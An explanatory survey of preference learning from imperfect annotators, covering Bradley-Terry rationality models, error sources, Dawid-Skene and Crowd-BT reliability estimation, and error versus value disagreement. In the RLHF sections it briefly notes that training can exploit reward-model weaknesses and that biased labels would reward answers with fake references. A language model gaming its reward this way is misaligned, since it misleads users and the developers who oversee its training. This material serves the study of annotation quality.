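# Learning preferences from imperfect annotators: active learning, bandit methods and transfer between annotator pools

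## What is a preference label, and how does error enter it?

Preference learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that estimates how good things are from people's choices between them. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that people tell two things apart more reliably than they put a number on either. Examiners have since used paired comparisons to grade essays, and developers now use them to train the language models behind chatbots. The people who make the choices are called annotators, though a program can do the same job. Annotators misread, get tired and guess, and a model that treats every answer as correct will learn their mistakes as well as their preferences.

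Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use PRISM, a public collection of people's judgements on language models, as the running example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In a typical comparison from PRISM, the question was "Do you know who the South African president is?" One model replied with a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 replied that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised the user to check a recent source because political positions can change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

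That choice is a preference label, and it records only that the annotator preferred the second answer to the first. The learner's task is to estimate each answer's utility, a number that could be used to predict choices between answers that nobody has compared yet. The label doesn't show how much better the second answer was or why the annotator chose it. The second answer was more up to date, but it was also many times longer and more careful in tone, and an annotator who knew nothing about South African politics might have chosen it for its length or tone. Some projects also ask annotators how strong their preference is. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did so at the AI company Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then discarded the choices with the weakest grade and counted all the others equally.

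Much of the recent data comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Liu and colleagues break into three steps. Engineers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people. They then collect comparisons between the model's answers and use them to fit a reward model, which predicts a utility (in this setting, a "reward") for any new answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point, because training can exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Label errors reach the finished system through the reward model, and if they consistently favor one kind of answer, training rewards that kind of answer.

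### The Bradley-Terry model

Nobody observes a utility directly, so the learner needs an assumption that links utilities to choices. The usual one goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, write it with an extra parameter for how reliable the annotator is:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(i) − U(j))))

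Here P(i over j) is the chance that the annotator picks option i, U(i) and U(j) are the options' utilities, and β, which is zero or larger, is the annotator's rationality parameter. If the options are equally good, the chance is one half for every annotator. As U(i) increases relative to U(j), the chance rises towards one along an S-shaped curve, the logistic function. An annotator with β = 0 answers at random, while one with a very large β almost always picks the better option.

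Suppose the better option leads by a utility of 1. An annotator with β = 0.3 picks it 57% of the time, one with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 gets to 95%. Other gaps give other figures:

| Utility gap | β = 0.3 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 52% | 57% |
| 1 | 57% | 73% | 95% |
| 3 | 71% | 95% | over 99.9% |

In each column, the annotator does worse as the comparison gets closer. Even the annotator with β = 3 is barely better than chance when the gap is 0.1.

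Real people show some of this pattern. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same side 68% of the time overall, 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the participants were judging answers to questions from their own chat histories, so it is hard to argue that someone else knew better what they wanted. An annotator who picks the truly preferred answer with probability p will agree with an independent repeat with probability p² + (1 − p)². Ignoring ties and assuming that all 75 comparisons were equally hard, self-agreement of 68% corresponds to p = 80%.

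Bai and colleagues also found some evidence for the shape of the curve. They compared the difference between two answers' reward-model scores with how often annotators had preferred the higher-scoring answer. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the results lay very close to the logistic curve. A model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. This supports the formula for a whole pool of annotators on familiar material, but any single annotator could still behave quite differently.

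### What the labels cannot reveal

The formula depends only on the difference between two utilities. Adding 100 to every utility leaves every predicted choice the same, so we can't tell from any number of labels whether two answers are both excellent or both poor. Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone fitting a reward model must either fix a zero point by convention or use the scores only to compare and rank.

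The scale of the utilities is also arbitrary. Multiplying all utilities by ten and dividing β by ten changes nothing observable, because the probability depends on the product of β and the utility gap. Bai and colleagues in effect do this rescaling when they convert reward scores into Elo ratings, the points system used in chess. A gap of one unit of reward score equals about 174 Elo points and means that the better answer wins 73% of the time.

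Freedman and colleagues use the same fact to compare annotators. If P is the share of the time an annotator picks the worse of two options, then ln(1/P − 1) equals β multiplied by the utility gap between them. This value is about 2.9 for an annotator who picks the worse option 5% of the time and about 1.0 for one who does so 27% of the time. If both judged the same pair and have the same utilities, the first annotator's β is roughly three times the second's, however the utilities are scaled. The labels don't determine the utility gap, so the two β values could be 3 and 1 or 1.5 and 0.5. The method also requires knowing which option is worse, and estimating reliability without that knowledge is harder.

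Annotators' mistakes are useful because, as Freedman and colleagues point out, the frequency of errors carries information about how much better one option is than the other. An annotator who never errs picks the better option whether the gap is small or large, so those choices show only which option is better.

### Where the errors come from

The model assumes that errors are independent, so one wrong label does not make the next more likely. It also assumes that errors are unbiased, so only utility makes an annotator favor one option over another. Some real errors fit these assumptions well, but others barely fit them.

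A low β describes inattention adequately, and better than it describes other kinds of error. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator in PRISM who scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that merely repeated the question. These were scores on a 100-point scale, not comparisons, but careless clicking affects both in much the same way.

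The formula fits fatigue less well, because it keeps β fixed while people's concentration changes. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) lists fatigue, distraction and frustration among the effects of repetitive labelling, and *Bias in the Loop* (2025) notes that attention is often greatest at the start of a task. A learner could account for this by letting β fall over a session. The harder problem is that people who want to save effort favour certain answers. Survey researchers have long known that respondents learn to avoid answers that trigger a follow-up question, and *Bias in the Loop* cites evidence that annotators do the same.

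Annotators' lack of knowledge can also bias labels systematically. Bai and colleagues told their annotators that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and the annotators often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. These errors favoured answers that looked well sourced, so they would not cancel over many labels as random guesses would. A reward model fitted to such labels would give answers higher scores for including fake references.

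The order in which the options appear also influences the label, as recent measurements on AI annotators show. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the answer shown first won the majority of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. The count for GPT-4.1-mini was 17 of 29, which could easily be chance. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve AI annotators, showed each pair in both orders, and on average the annotators kept their verdict in 64.8% of comparisons. They chose the first position both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second position both times in 4.2%.

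Surface features such as length can also introduce error. On the comparisons in *PRIMEAPE*, people chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time and AI annotators 64.9%. These figures don't prove a bias toward length, since longer answers often contain more of what the user asked for.

Order and length each add a term to β(U(i) − U(j)). If that term is 0.5 in favour of the first position, an annotator would pick the first of two equally good answers 62% of the time. Researchers can shuffle the order so that each option has the advantage half the time, which turns the bias into ordinary noise. An answer's length, however, stays the same in every comparison, so unless someone produces versions of the same answer at different lengths, the estimated utility will include the effect of length.

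Collecting more labels for each comparison reduces random error. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports that replacing one annotator's label with the most common label of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. A majority vote doesn't correct a bias that all three annotators share.

Ghafouri and colleagues raise the more basic objection that some labels have no preference behind them. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which the model can represent. Someone who has no opinion, or who is reacting to the wording, can produce similar figures for different reasons. They also argue that inconsistent annotators' ratings lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points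 lower than the more consistent half, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of this may be an artefact of the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The objection is still a strong one for questions about values. It is weaker for comparisons in which one answer is plainly worse, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that those judgements probably do rest on stable preferences.

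### Why expert labels are noisy too

An expert's label can be wrong. The chance of a correct label depends on the product of β and the gap between the two options. Expertise raises β but does not widen the gap, so an expert's label will be uncertain when the two options are about equally good.

For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to compare answers to 30 legal tasks. A language model had written the answers under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. The lawyers picked the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time and agreed with the majority of their colleagues 66.2% of the time, although they generally saw different versions of the answers. The researchers deliberately made the differences subtle, so these figures are a poor guide to lawyers' accuracy on easy cases. The pooled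 judgements closely matched the intended ranking, with a mean rank correlation of 0.908, as one would expect if many of the individual errors cancelled out.

Some of that success may reflect length rather than legal judgement, because the better answers were mostly longer. Yang and colleagues had returning lawyers judge 300 pairs again with the length advantage reversed, and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' edge over chance was associated with length. That would leave fewer than six of the roughly 17 percentage points not associated with length. The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and they warn that thorough legal work may need more words.

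Researchers who write the instructions also disagree with each other at times. In Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, pairs of researchers agreed on 73% of comparisons. The rate fell to about 65% on the hardest comparisons and rose to about 95% where the researchers had discussed the comparison. The higher rate alone doesn't show whether discussion exposed details that one researcher had missed or whether one gave way to the other.

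Freedman and colleagues report that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in early RLHF papers. The lower figure matches Stiennon and colleagues, whose annotators agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the upper one matches Bai and colleagues, who found average agreement of about 63%. These figures date from 2020 and 2022 and describe the annotators and tasks of those projects. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which is usually cited with them, reports agreement among annotators rather than between annotators and researchers. That agreement was 72.6% for the annotators who produced the training data and 77.3% for a separate group.

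A disagreement rate is also different from an error rate. If annotators and researchers shared the same utilities and were equally fallible, disagreement of 23% would mean that each side erred about 13% of the time, and disagreement of 37% would mean about a quarter. Whether a disagreement counts as an error also depends on whose judgement the label is supposed to represent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) separates projects in which annotators extend the designers' judgement from those in which their answers are evidence about a question the designers have not settled. Bai and colleagues' project is of the second kind, because they let annotators interpret "helpful" for themselves. In the first kind of project, a departure from the researchers' view counts as a mistake, but in the second the researchers may be wrong. If the two sides want different things, they may disagree without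 either having made a mistake.

### Active learning and bandits

In active learning, the learner chooses which labels to request instead of taking whatever labels arrive. It uses an acquisition rule, which scores each possible query by how useful the answer is likely to be. The best-known rule, uncertainty sampling, selects the case where the current model's prediction is least certain. In *Let Me At Least Learn What You Really Like*, Gopalakrishnan and Soni (2020) tested a variant that also favours options with high predicted scores. They reported modest gains over plain uncertainty sampling in the extreme regions they cared about most. They used a simulated annotator whose ratings contained random noise that averaged zero. Such results do not show how well the rule would work if annotators' errors leaned in one direction, for example if they favoured long answers.

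In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward whose average it does not know in advance. The goal is a high total reward, so trying an unfamiliar option is worthwhile only if the information gained makes up for any reward lost. Regret measures how much reward the learner has lost compared with picking the best option from the start. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options and sees only which one won, so its only feedback is a preference label, which can contain the same errors as any other.

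## How can an annotator's reliability be measured when the right answers are unknown?

The simplest way to measure an annotator's reliability is to mix in some questions whose answers the researchers know, and count the mistakes. Crowdsourcing projects call these gold questions. For preference labels, a gold question is a pair in which one option is clearly better, such as a correct answer beside a wrong one. Researchers can also create the difference in quality themselves, as Yang and colleagues did when they had a language model write legal answers at three intended levels of quality.

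A handful of gold questions gives only a rough measure of reliability. Someone who guesses will get at least four out of five right 19% of the time, and an annotator with an accuracy of 90% will get fewer than four right 8% of the time. With twenty questions and a pass mark of fifteen, those figures drop to about 2% and 1%, but asking every annotator twenty questions can require many extra answers. In *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013), 624 annotators judged which of two texts was harder to read, making 12,728 comparisons in total and at most 40 each. Twenty gold questions each would have required another 12,480 answers, which would have added no information about the texts.

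Starting from a cautious assumption about an annotator's accuracy makes it safer to estimate that accuracy from a few answers. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) describes software that by default treats each annotator roughly as if they had already answered eight questions and got 60% right. An annotator who then gets nine out of ten gold questions right has an estimated accuracy of 77% rather than 90%.

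Gold questions also tend to be easy, because researchers are surest of the answer when the gap between the two items is wide. They therefore overstate how well an annotator will do on ordinary pairs. Chen and colleagues suggest a cheap substitute for expert answers: treat a pair as gold if more than ten annotators have judged it and at least 90% of them agree. This rule favours easy pairs even more strongly, and because it measures agreement with the crowd, it counts correct answers as errors when the crowd is wrong.

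### The Dawid-Skene model

The problem arose early in medicine, where a definitive diagnosis can be risky or expensive to obtain. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of people who fill in patient records when the correct entries are unknown. Their model assumes that every question has one right answer from a fixed list. For preference labels, this means assuming that annotators share the same utilities and differ only in how often they err.

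Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each label for each right answer. Here is one for an annotator who compares two answers shown in order:

| Better answer | Picks the first | Picks the second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% |
| Second | 30% | 70% |

This annotator tends to favour whichever answer appears first. If the better answer comes first half the time, the annotator's overall accuracy is 80%, and that figure alone would not show the bias.

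The model also assumes that annotators err independently once the right answer is fixed, so Ben's mistake on a question makes Carl's no more likely. The probability of the labels y₁ to y_J that J annotators give to one question is then

P(y₁, …, y_J) = Σₖ πₖ × θ₁(k, y₁) × … × θ_J(k, y_J)

Here πₖ is the share of questions whose right answer is k, and θⱼ(k, yⱼ) is the entry in annotator j's confusion matrix for giving label yⱼ when the right answer is k. The sum runs over every possible right answer because the right one is unknown.

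Dawid and Skene used the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm to search for the matrices that make the observed labels most probable. The algorithm can start by treating the majority vote on each question as correct and filling in each annotator's matrix by counting. It then uses the matrices to calculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to annotators with fewer estimated errors. It recounts using these probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

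Suppose answers A and B are equally likely beforehand and, whichever is right, Ana has an accuracy of 0.9 and Ben and Carl each have 0.6. Ana says A, while Ben and Carl say B. Ana's label multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Ben's and Carl's labels each divide them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds for A are therefore 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so A has a probability of 0.80 even though the majority chose B. Six annotators like Ben would all have to say B to outweigh Ana.

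When the algorithm next estimates accuracies, it counts Ana's answer to this question as 0.8 of a correct answer, and Ben's and Carl's as 0.2 each. If Ana's answers to three questions counted as 0.8, 0.95 and 0.6, her new estimated accuracy would be the average, 0.78.

### Why agreement carries information about accuracy

It may seem circular to judge annotators by answers that come from the same annotators. But accurate annotators agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do, because there is one way to be right and independent mistakes seldom coincide. Ana and Ben agree when both are right or both are wrong:

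0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%

Ana and Carl also agree 58% of the time, and Ben and Carl only 52%.

Accuracies can be worked out from these rates by expressing each accuracy p as an edge over guessing, a = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for someone who is always right. For any two annotators, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their edges. That product is 0.16 for Ana and Ben, 0.16 for Ana and Carl, and 0.04 for Ben and Carl. Multiplying the two products that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64, which is the square of Ana's edge. Her edge is therefore 0.8, and her accuracy is 0.9, which can be calculated without any gold questions.

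The calculation needs three annotators. If only Ana and Ben had labelled the data, an agreement rate of 58% would fit accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 just as well as 0.7 for both. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for using three observers because two fallible observers do not provide enough information to estimate their error rates.

Even with three annotators, the agreement rates are consistent with two opposite sets of accuracies. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, with every right answer reversed. The usual solution is to assume that annotators are right more often than wrong.

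*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reviews the conditions under which the labels determine full confusion matrices, a property called identifiability. Annotators must err independently of one another given the right answer. At least three must label enough of the same questions to show how often each combination of their labels occurs. Their matrices must also be non-singular. With two options, this means that an annotator's chance of picking A must depend on whether A is right, which rules out guessers. Under these conditions, the labels determine everything except which estimated answer corresponds to which real one, and assuming that annotators are mostly right resolves this. Data on pairs of annotators can also be enough if the pool divides into two groups that each contain a near-perfect expert for each possible answer.

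Identifiability doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find the right solution. EM can stop at estimates that no small change would improve, even when better ones exist, so the initial estimates matter. Pullin and colleagues note that EM often returns error rates of exactly zero, as it did in Dawid and Skene's own paper. An annotator with an estimated error rate of zero would outweigh any number of others, which is one reason to use Pullin and colleagues' more cautious starting assumption here too.

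Ibrahim and colleagues report error rates on three datasets from the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk:

| Task | Questions | Annotators | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene with EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | 19,033 | 762 | 34.85% | 30.02% |
| Bird identification | 108 | 39 | 21.29% | 12.03% |
| Whether one text implies another | 800 | 164 | 10.31% | 7.25% |

Modelling the annotators helped on all three tasks, though it still got three in ten answers wrong on document retrieval. A simpler model, which assumed each annotator was either reliable or guessing, got 39.75% of the text-implication questions wrong, nearly four times the rate for majority voting. Researchers could detect this failure because all three tasks have reference answers, which preference tasks usually lack.

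### From separate questions to comparisons

Dawid and Skene's model treats each question as unrelated to the others, but comparisons are related. Knowing that A beats B and B beats C gives some reason to expect A to beat C. Treating comparisons separately also means collecting several labels for every pair. A hundred options make 4,950 pairs, and most projects can't afford that many labels.

Chen and colleagues combined annotator reliability with the Bradley-Terry model in a method they named Crowd-BT. Each annotator has a parameter η, the probability of agreeing with the true preference. If S is the ordinary Bradley-Terry chance that i beats j (with β = 1), then

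P(annotator picks i over j) = η × S + (1 − η) × (1 − S)

An annotator with η = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model. With η = 0.5, the annotator chooses i over j with probability one half whatever the utilities are, so their labels have no effect on the ranking. With η = 0, the annotator reliably answers in reverse, and a label for i counts as a label for j.

Reversed annotators can be detected because their labels contradict a ranking that other people's labels support. For example, if an annotator picks the better option only one time in ten on pairs with an estimated utility gap of 3, where S is 95%, the value of η that fits is about 0.06. The annotator may have misread the instructions or may be giving wrong answers on purpose, but either way the labels are informative once the method reverses them.

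To fit the model, Chen and colleagues set every η to 1 and estimate the utilities, then hold the utilities fixed and estimate every η, and alternate between these two estimates. This usually works if most annotators are good. In a simulation with 100 options and 100 annotators of average quality 0.667, Crowd-BT ordered 86.9% of pairs correctly, against 80.0% for a plain Bradley-Terry model. When the average quality was 0.333, so that most annotators leaned towards the wrong answer, Crowd-BT ordered only 10.9% correctly because it had recovered most of the ranking in reverse. Reversing all the utilities and replacing every η with 1 − η leaves the probability of every label unchanged, so the labels alone cannot determine which of the two rankings is right. Starting each η from the annotator's score on just five gold pairs raised accuracy to 89.7%. Five pairs are too few to measure an annotator's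 quality well, but they were enough to identify the correct direction of the ranking.

The method does not need many labels on the same pair. In another simulation, Chen and colleagues distributed 4,000 labels across pairs in different ways. Accuracy was 95.5% when they labelled 4,000 pairs once each, and 79.3% when they labelled 200 pairs twenty times each. Estimated and true annotator quality correlated at 0.945 or higher in every arrangement. Annotators who label different pairs can still be checked against one another if the pairs involve the same options, because the model assumes an option has the same utility in every pair. The reliability estimates therefore depend on the Bradley-Terry model being roughly right.

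The benefit was smaller with real annotators. On the reading-difficulty comparisons, with each model at its best setting, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly and the plain model 68.2%. These annotators were already fairly good, and Crowd-BT estimated that about half of them were perfect, so there was little for it to correct. The simulated annotators had also matched the method's assumption that annotators flip their answers with a fixed probability.

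### A constant flip probability or a β?

Crowd-BT's η and the rationality parameter β describe different kinds of unreliability. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) presents the Bradley-Terry model as a comparison of true scores with random noise added. A low β means more noise, but the annotator still rarely errs when the true scores are far enough apart. Crowd-BT instead flips the result after the comparison, with the same probability for every pair, however obvious the right answer is.

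The difference is hard to see on close comparisons. The table gives the chance of picking the better option for an annotator with η = 0.8 and for one with β = 0.57, a value chosen to make the two match at a gap of 1:

| Utility gap | η = 0.8 | β = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 51% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 77% | 85% |
| 6 | 80% | 97% |

Easy pairs therefore separate carelessness from poor discernment. An annotator who clicks at random 40% of the time and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model has η = 0.8 and still makes mistakes at a gap of 6, whereas one who pays attention but can't see small differences makes almost none at that gap.

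Choosing the wrong description of an annotator's errors distorts the estimated utilities. If an annotator has β = 1, a mistake at a gap of 6 should happen about once in 400 comparisons. When a careless annotator makes several such mistakes, a model with only β must fit them by underestimating the gap or by treating the annotator as unreliable on every comparison. Crowd-BT can account for them with the flip probability, but it gives every attentive annotator the same β. A model could include both parameters, but it would need more labels per annotator.

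In Freedman and colleagues' formulation, β cannot fall below zero, so it also cannot represent an annotator who answers in reverse. Chen and colleagues criticize an earlier method, which expressed quality as a variance, for the same limitation. That method came second to Crowd-BT on the reading-difficulty data.

### Estimating β from a shared pair

Accuracy alone is not enough to compare annotators by β, because an annotator given easy pairs can look as accurate as a more sensitive one given hard pairs. Freedman and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every annotator the same pair. Their Theorem 6.1 is the basis of the formula ln(1/P − 1), where P is an annotator's error rate on that pair. The formula puts all the estimates of β on one scale, and if the gap in value between the two options is known, dividing by it gives β itself.

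The two options in the pair must differ in quality, but not so much that an annotator never errs, because then P is zero and the estimate is infinite. If the options are equally good, everyone appears to be guessing. A precise estimate also takes many answers. For an annotator who errs 27% of the time, fifty independent answers give an estimate of about 1.0 with a standard error of 0.3. But people who see the same pair fifty times will remember what they said, so their answers would not be independent. It is more practical to give every annotator the same set of different pairs. Annotators with a higher β should still make fewer mistakes on the set, although the simple formula no longer applies.

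The theorem suits machines and medical tests better than people. In Freedman and colleagues' case study, the annotators are COVID-19 tests, and P comes from published studies of how often each test detects an infection across many patients. It is also clear which option is worse. For ordinary preferences, that knowledge has to come either from someone who supplies the answer, which makes the shared pair a kind of gold question, or from the majority of annotators.

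Freedman and colleagues tested the procedure in 100 simulations with two annotators whose β values were 0.01 and 1.0. After rescaling the larger estimate to 1, they found a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. An error of this size is small enough to distinguish a near-random annotator from a far better one, but it would often be too large to separate annotators with β values of 0.6 and 0.8, and such small differences are common in pools of people.

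### When the estimates fail

Shared mistakes distort the estimates most. Suppose that Ben and Carl, still right 60% of the time, now make the same mistakes, perhaps because both pick whichever answer is longer. They agree with each other 100% of the time and with Ana 58% of the time, as before. The calculation that recovered Ana's accuracy now estimates Ben and Carl's accuracy at 100% and Ana's at 58%, although hers is still 90%. The method will therefore adopt Ben and Carl's answer every time and be wrong on 40% of questions. Collecting more labels will make the estimates more precise without correcting them.

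Dependence is rarely so complete in practice, but it biases the estimates in the same direction. Torrance (1994) studied diagnostic tests and observers whose mistakes were related, and found that the usual estimates understate their error rates. If the group also contains independent observers, the estimates overstate those observers' error rates. A competent minority can look unreliable because it doesn't share the majority's mistakes. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of rationality may correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and a learner that uses them to choose whom to ask could consult some groups too rarely.

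Sparse overlap causes a different problem. Ben and Carl's original agreement rate is 52%, and guessing would produce 50%. Distinguishing the two rates at the usual level of statistical confidence would take about 2,500 questions that both had labelled. Good annotators need far less overlap, and a large pool offers more people to compare with, but a typical preference dataset has only one label per pair and many annotators who contributed a few dozen labels. Reliability estimates for those annotators depend mostly on the starting assumption.

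Reliability can also vary between questions. If an annotator labels equal numbers of medical and legal questions, with 95% accuracy on the medical ones and 60% on the legal ones, a single estimate of their accuracy will be near 78%. Relying on that estimate gives their medical labels too little weight and their legal labels too much. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, add that performance may also change as people tire. Separate estimates for each topic or period would help, but each would be based on fewer labels. Ibrahim and colleagues describe models that add a difficulty term for every question, which also means estimating more parameters from the same data.

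Some methods relax the independence assumption. The one that Ibrahim and colleagues describe in most detail first groups annotators by how closely their answers correlate. It assumes that each group has a hidden answer, which is a noisy version of the right one, and that members' labels are noisy versions of their group's answer. Seven people who share a bias therefore count for little more than one. In a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups, adding this step improved both majority voting and the Dawid-Skene model. However, the researchers had built the groups into the data, and real annotators may not divide into such clear groups. Another method requires knowing which annotators influence one another, information that few projects would have.

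Grouping Ben and Carl as one source would not have helped Ana, because two independent sources are too few to show which is right. The extra information would have to come from outside, and a few gold questions chosen to test for the suspected bias would provide it. If the suspected bias is towards longer answers, pairs in which the longer answer is plainly wrong would quickly reveal it in Ben and Carl.

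## When annotators disagree, is it error or a difference in values?

The Dawid-Skene model and Crowd-BT both assume that annotators want the same thing. If Ana likes short answers while Ben and Carl like long ones, these methods will treat Ana as unreliable however carefully she chooses. Her disagreement with the others is a value difference, because it would remain even if nobody made a mistake. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise, by contrast, as a mismatch between the label an annotator gives and the annotator's own judgement.

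Error and differences in values can produce identical pooled labels. Suppose 1,000 people each compare answers A and B once, and 600 choose A. Perhaps everyone slightly prefers A but has a 40% chance of picking B by mistake. Perhaps 600 people prefer A, 400 prefer B and nobody makes a mistake. Or perhaps 70% prefer A and everyone makes a mistake a quarter of the time, which also gives 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60%. Asking another thousand people would produce about the same split, so it would not rule out any of these explanations.

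### Telling the two apart

Asking the same people again does help:

| Explanation of the 60/40 split | Two different people agree | One person repeats their choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, 40% errors | 52% | 52% |
| 70% prefer A, 25% errors | 52% | 63% |
| 60% prefer A, no errors | 52% | 100% |

If annotators agree with themselves no more often than with each other, their disagreement is no sign that their values differ. This comparison assumes that they don't remember their first answers, so the delay between rounds has to be long. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), annotators scored images a second time after five months. Their old and new scores had a rank correlation of 0.788, compared with 0.63 to 0.68 between different annotators. They differed more from one another than from their earlier selves, but because their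 own scores also shifted, some of the disagreement would have appeared even among identical annotators.

Judgements about values can be less stable. Ghafouri and colleagues found that when the same PluriHarms annotator rated two requests with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

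However, consistency does not prove that a disagreement is about values. An annotator who always picks the longer answer to save effort will be consistent, and so will one who reads the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both would pass a repeat test, and the remedy would be clearer instructions.

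Researchers can also look for patterns across questions, without repeating any, if they know who gave each label. Suppose two pairs each offer a short and a long answer, and 60% of people choose the long one each time. If everyone slightly prefers long answers and errs independently, 36% of people will choose the long answer both times. If 60% of people always want long answers, 60% will choose the long answer both times. Without annotator identities, researchers can't tell these cases apart, even with hundreds of labels per pair.

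Low agreement alone doesn't show whether ratings differ between demographic groups. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared five datasets using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Ratings of chatbot safety and toxic comments had low values, 0.24 and 0.27. Age helped to predict the toxicity ratings, but demographic traits had little to do with the safety ratings. Politeness ratings had the highest agreement, 0.44, but still differed clearly by race. The weak link between demographics and safety ratings doesn't show that those disagreements are errors, because people of the same age and race can want different things.

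Another approach is to ask annotators for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labeled how the two texts in each of 500 pairs were related, explained their labels, and then checked their own explanations and each other's. An average of 1.50 different labels per pair passed the annotators' checks of their own work, and 1.28 passed their colleagues' checks. If all the disagreement had been error and the checks had caught it, one label per pair would have remained. The colleagues' checks may remove too many labels, because a colleague can reject a reason that is merely unfamiliar.

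Two later analyses also point to real differences in interpretation. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that annotators who gave the same kind of reason were very likely to choose the same label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that certain annotators in VariErr consistently accepted or rejected certain colleagues' explanations, which independent mistakes would not produce. However, VariErr has only four annotators, and judging what a text implies differs from saying which answer one prefers.

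### Disagreement about chatbot answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on preference labels. It studies two datasets that had previously been released with only the annotators' combined verdicts. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. The paper counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging.

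They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, and these were the most common:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
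| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The table supports a weaker claim, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers rather than learning them from the annotators, and none of their ten categories was for carelessness. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a reader can usually find a sensible reason for a label that someone gave at random. Three of the researchers sorted the same pairs independently and agreed moderately (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect).

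The number of pairs on which annotators disagree doesn't distinguish error from a difference in values either, because ordinary noise can cause a lot of disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people's repeated choices implied an accuracy of about 80%. Four annotators with that accuracy and identical preferences would disagree on 59% of pairs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 39% in MultiPref, which excludes disagreements where every preference was slight.

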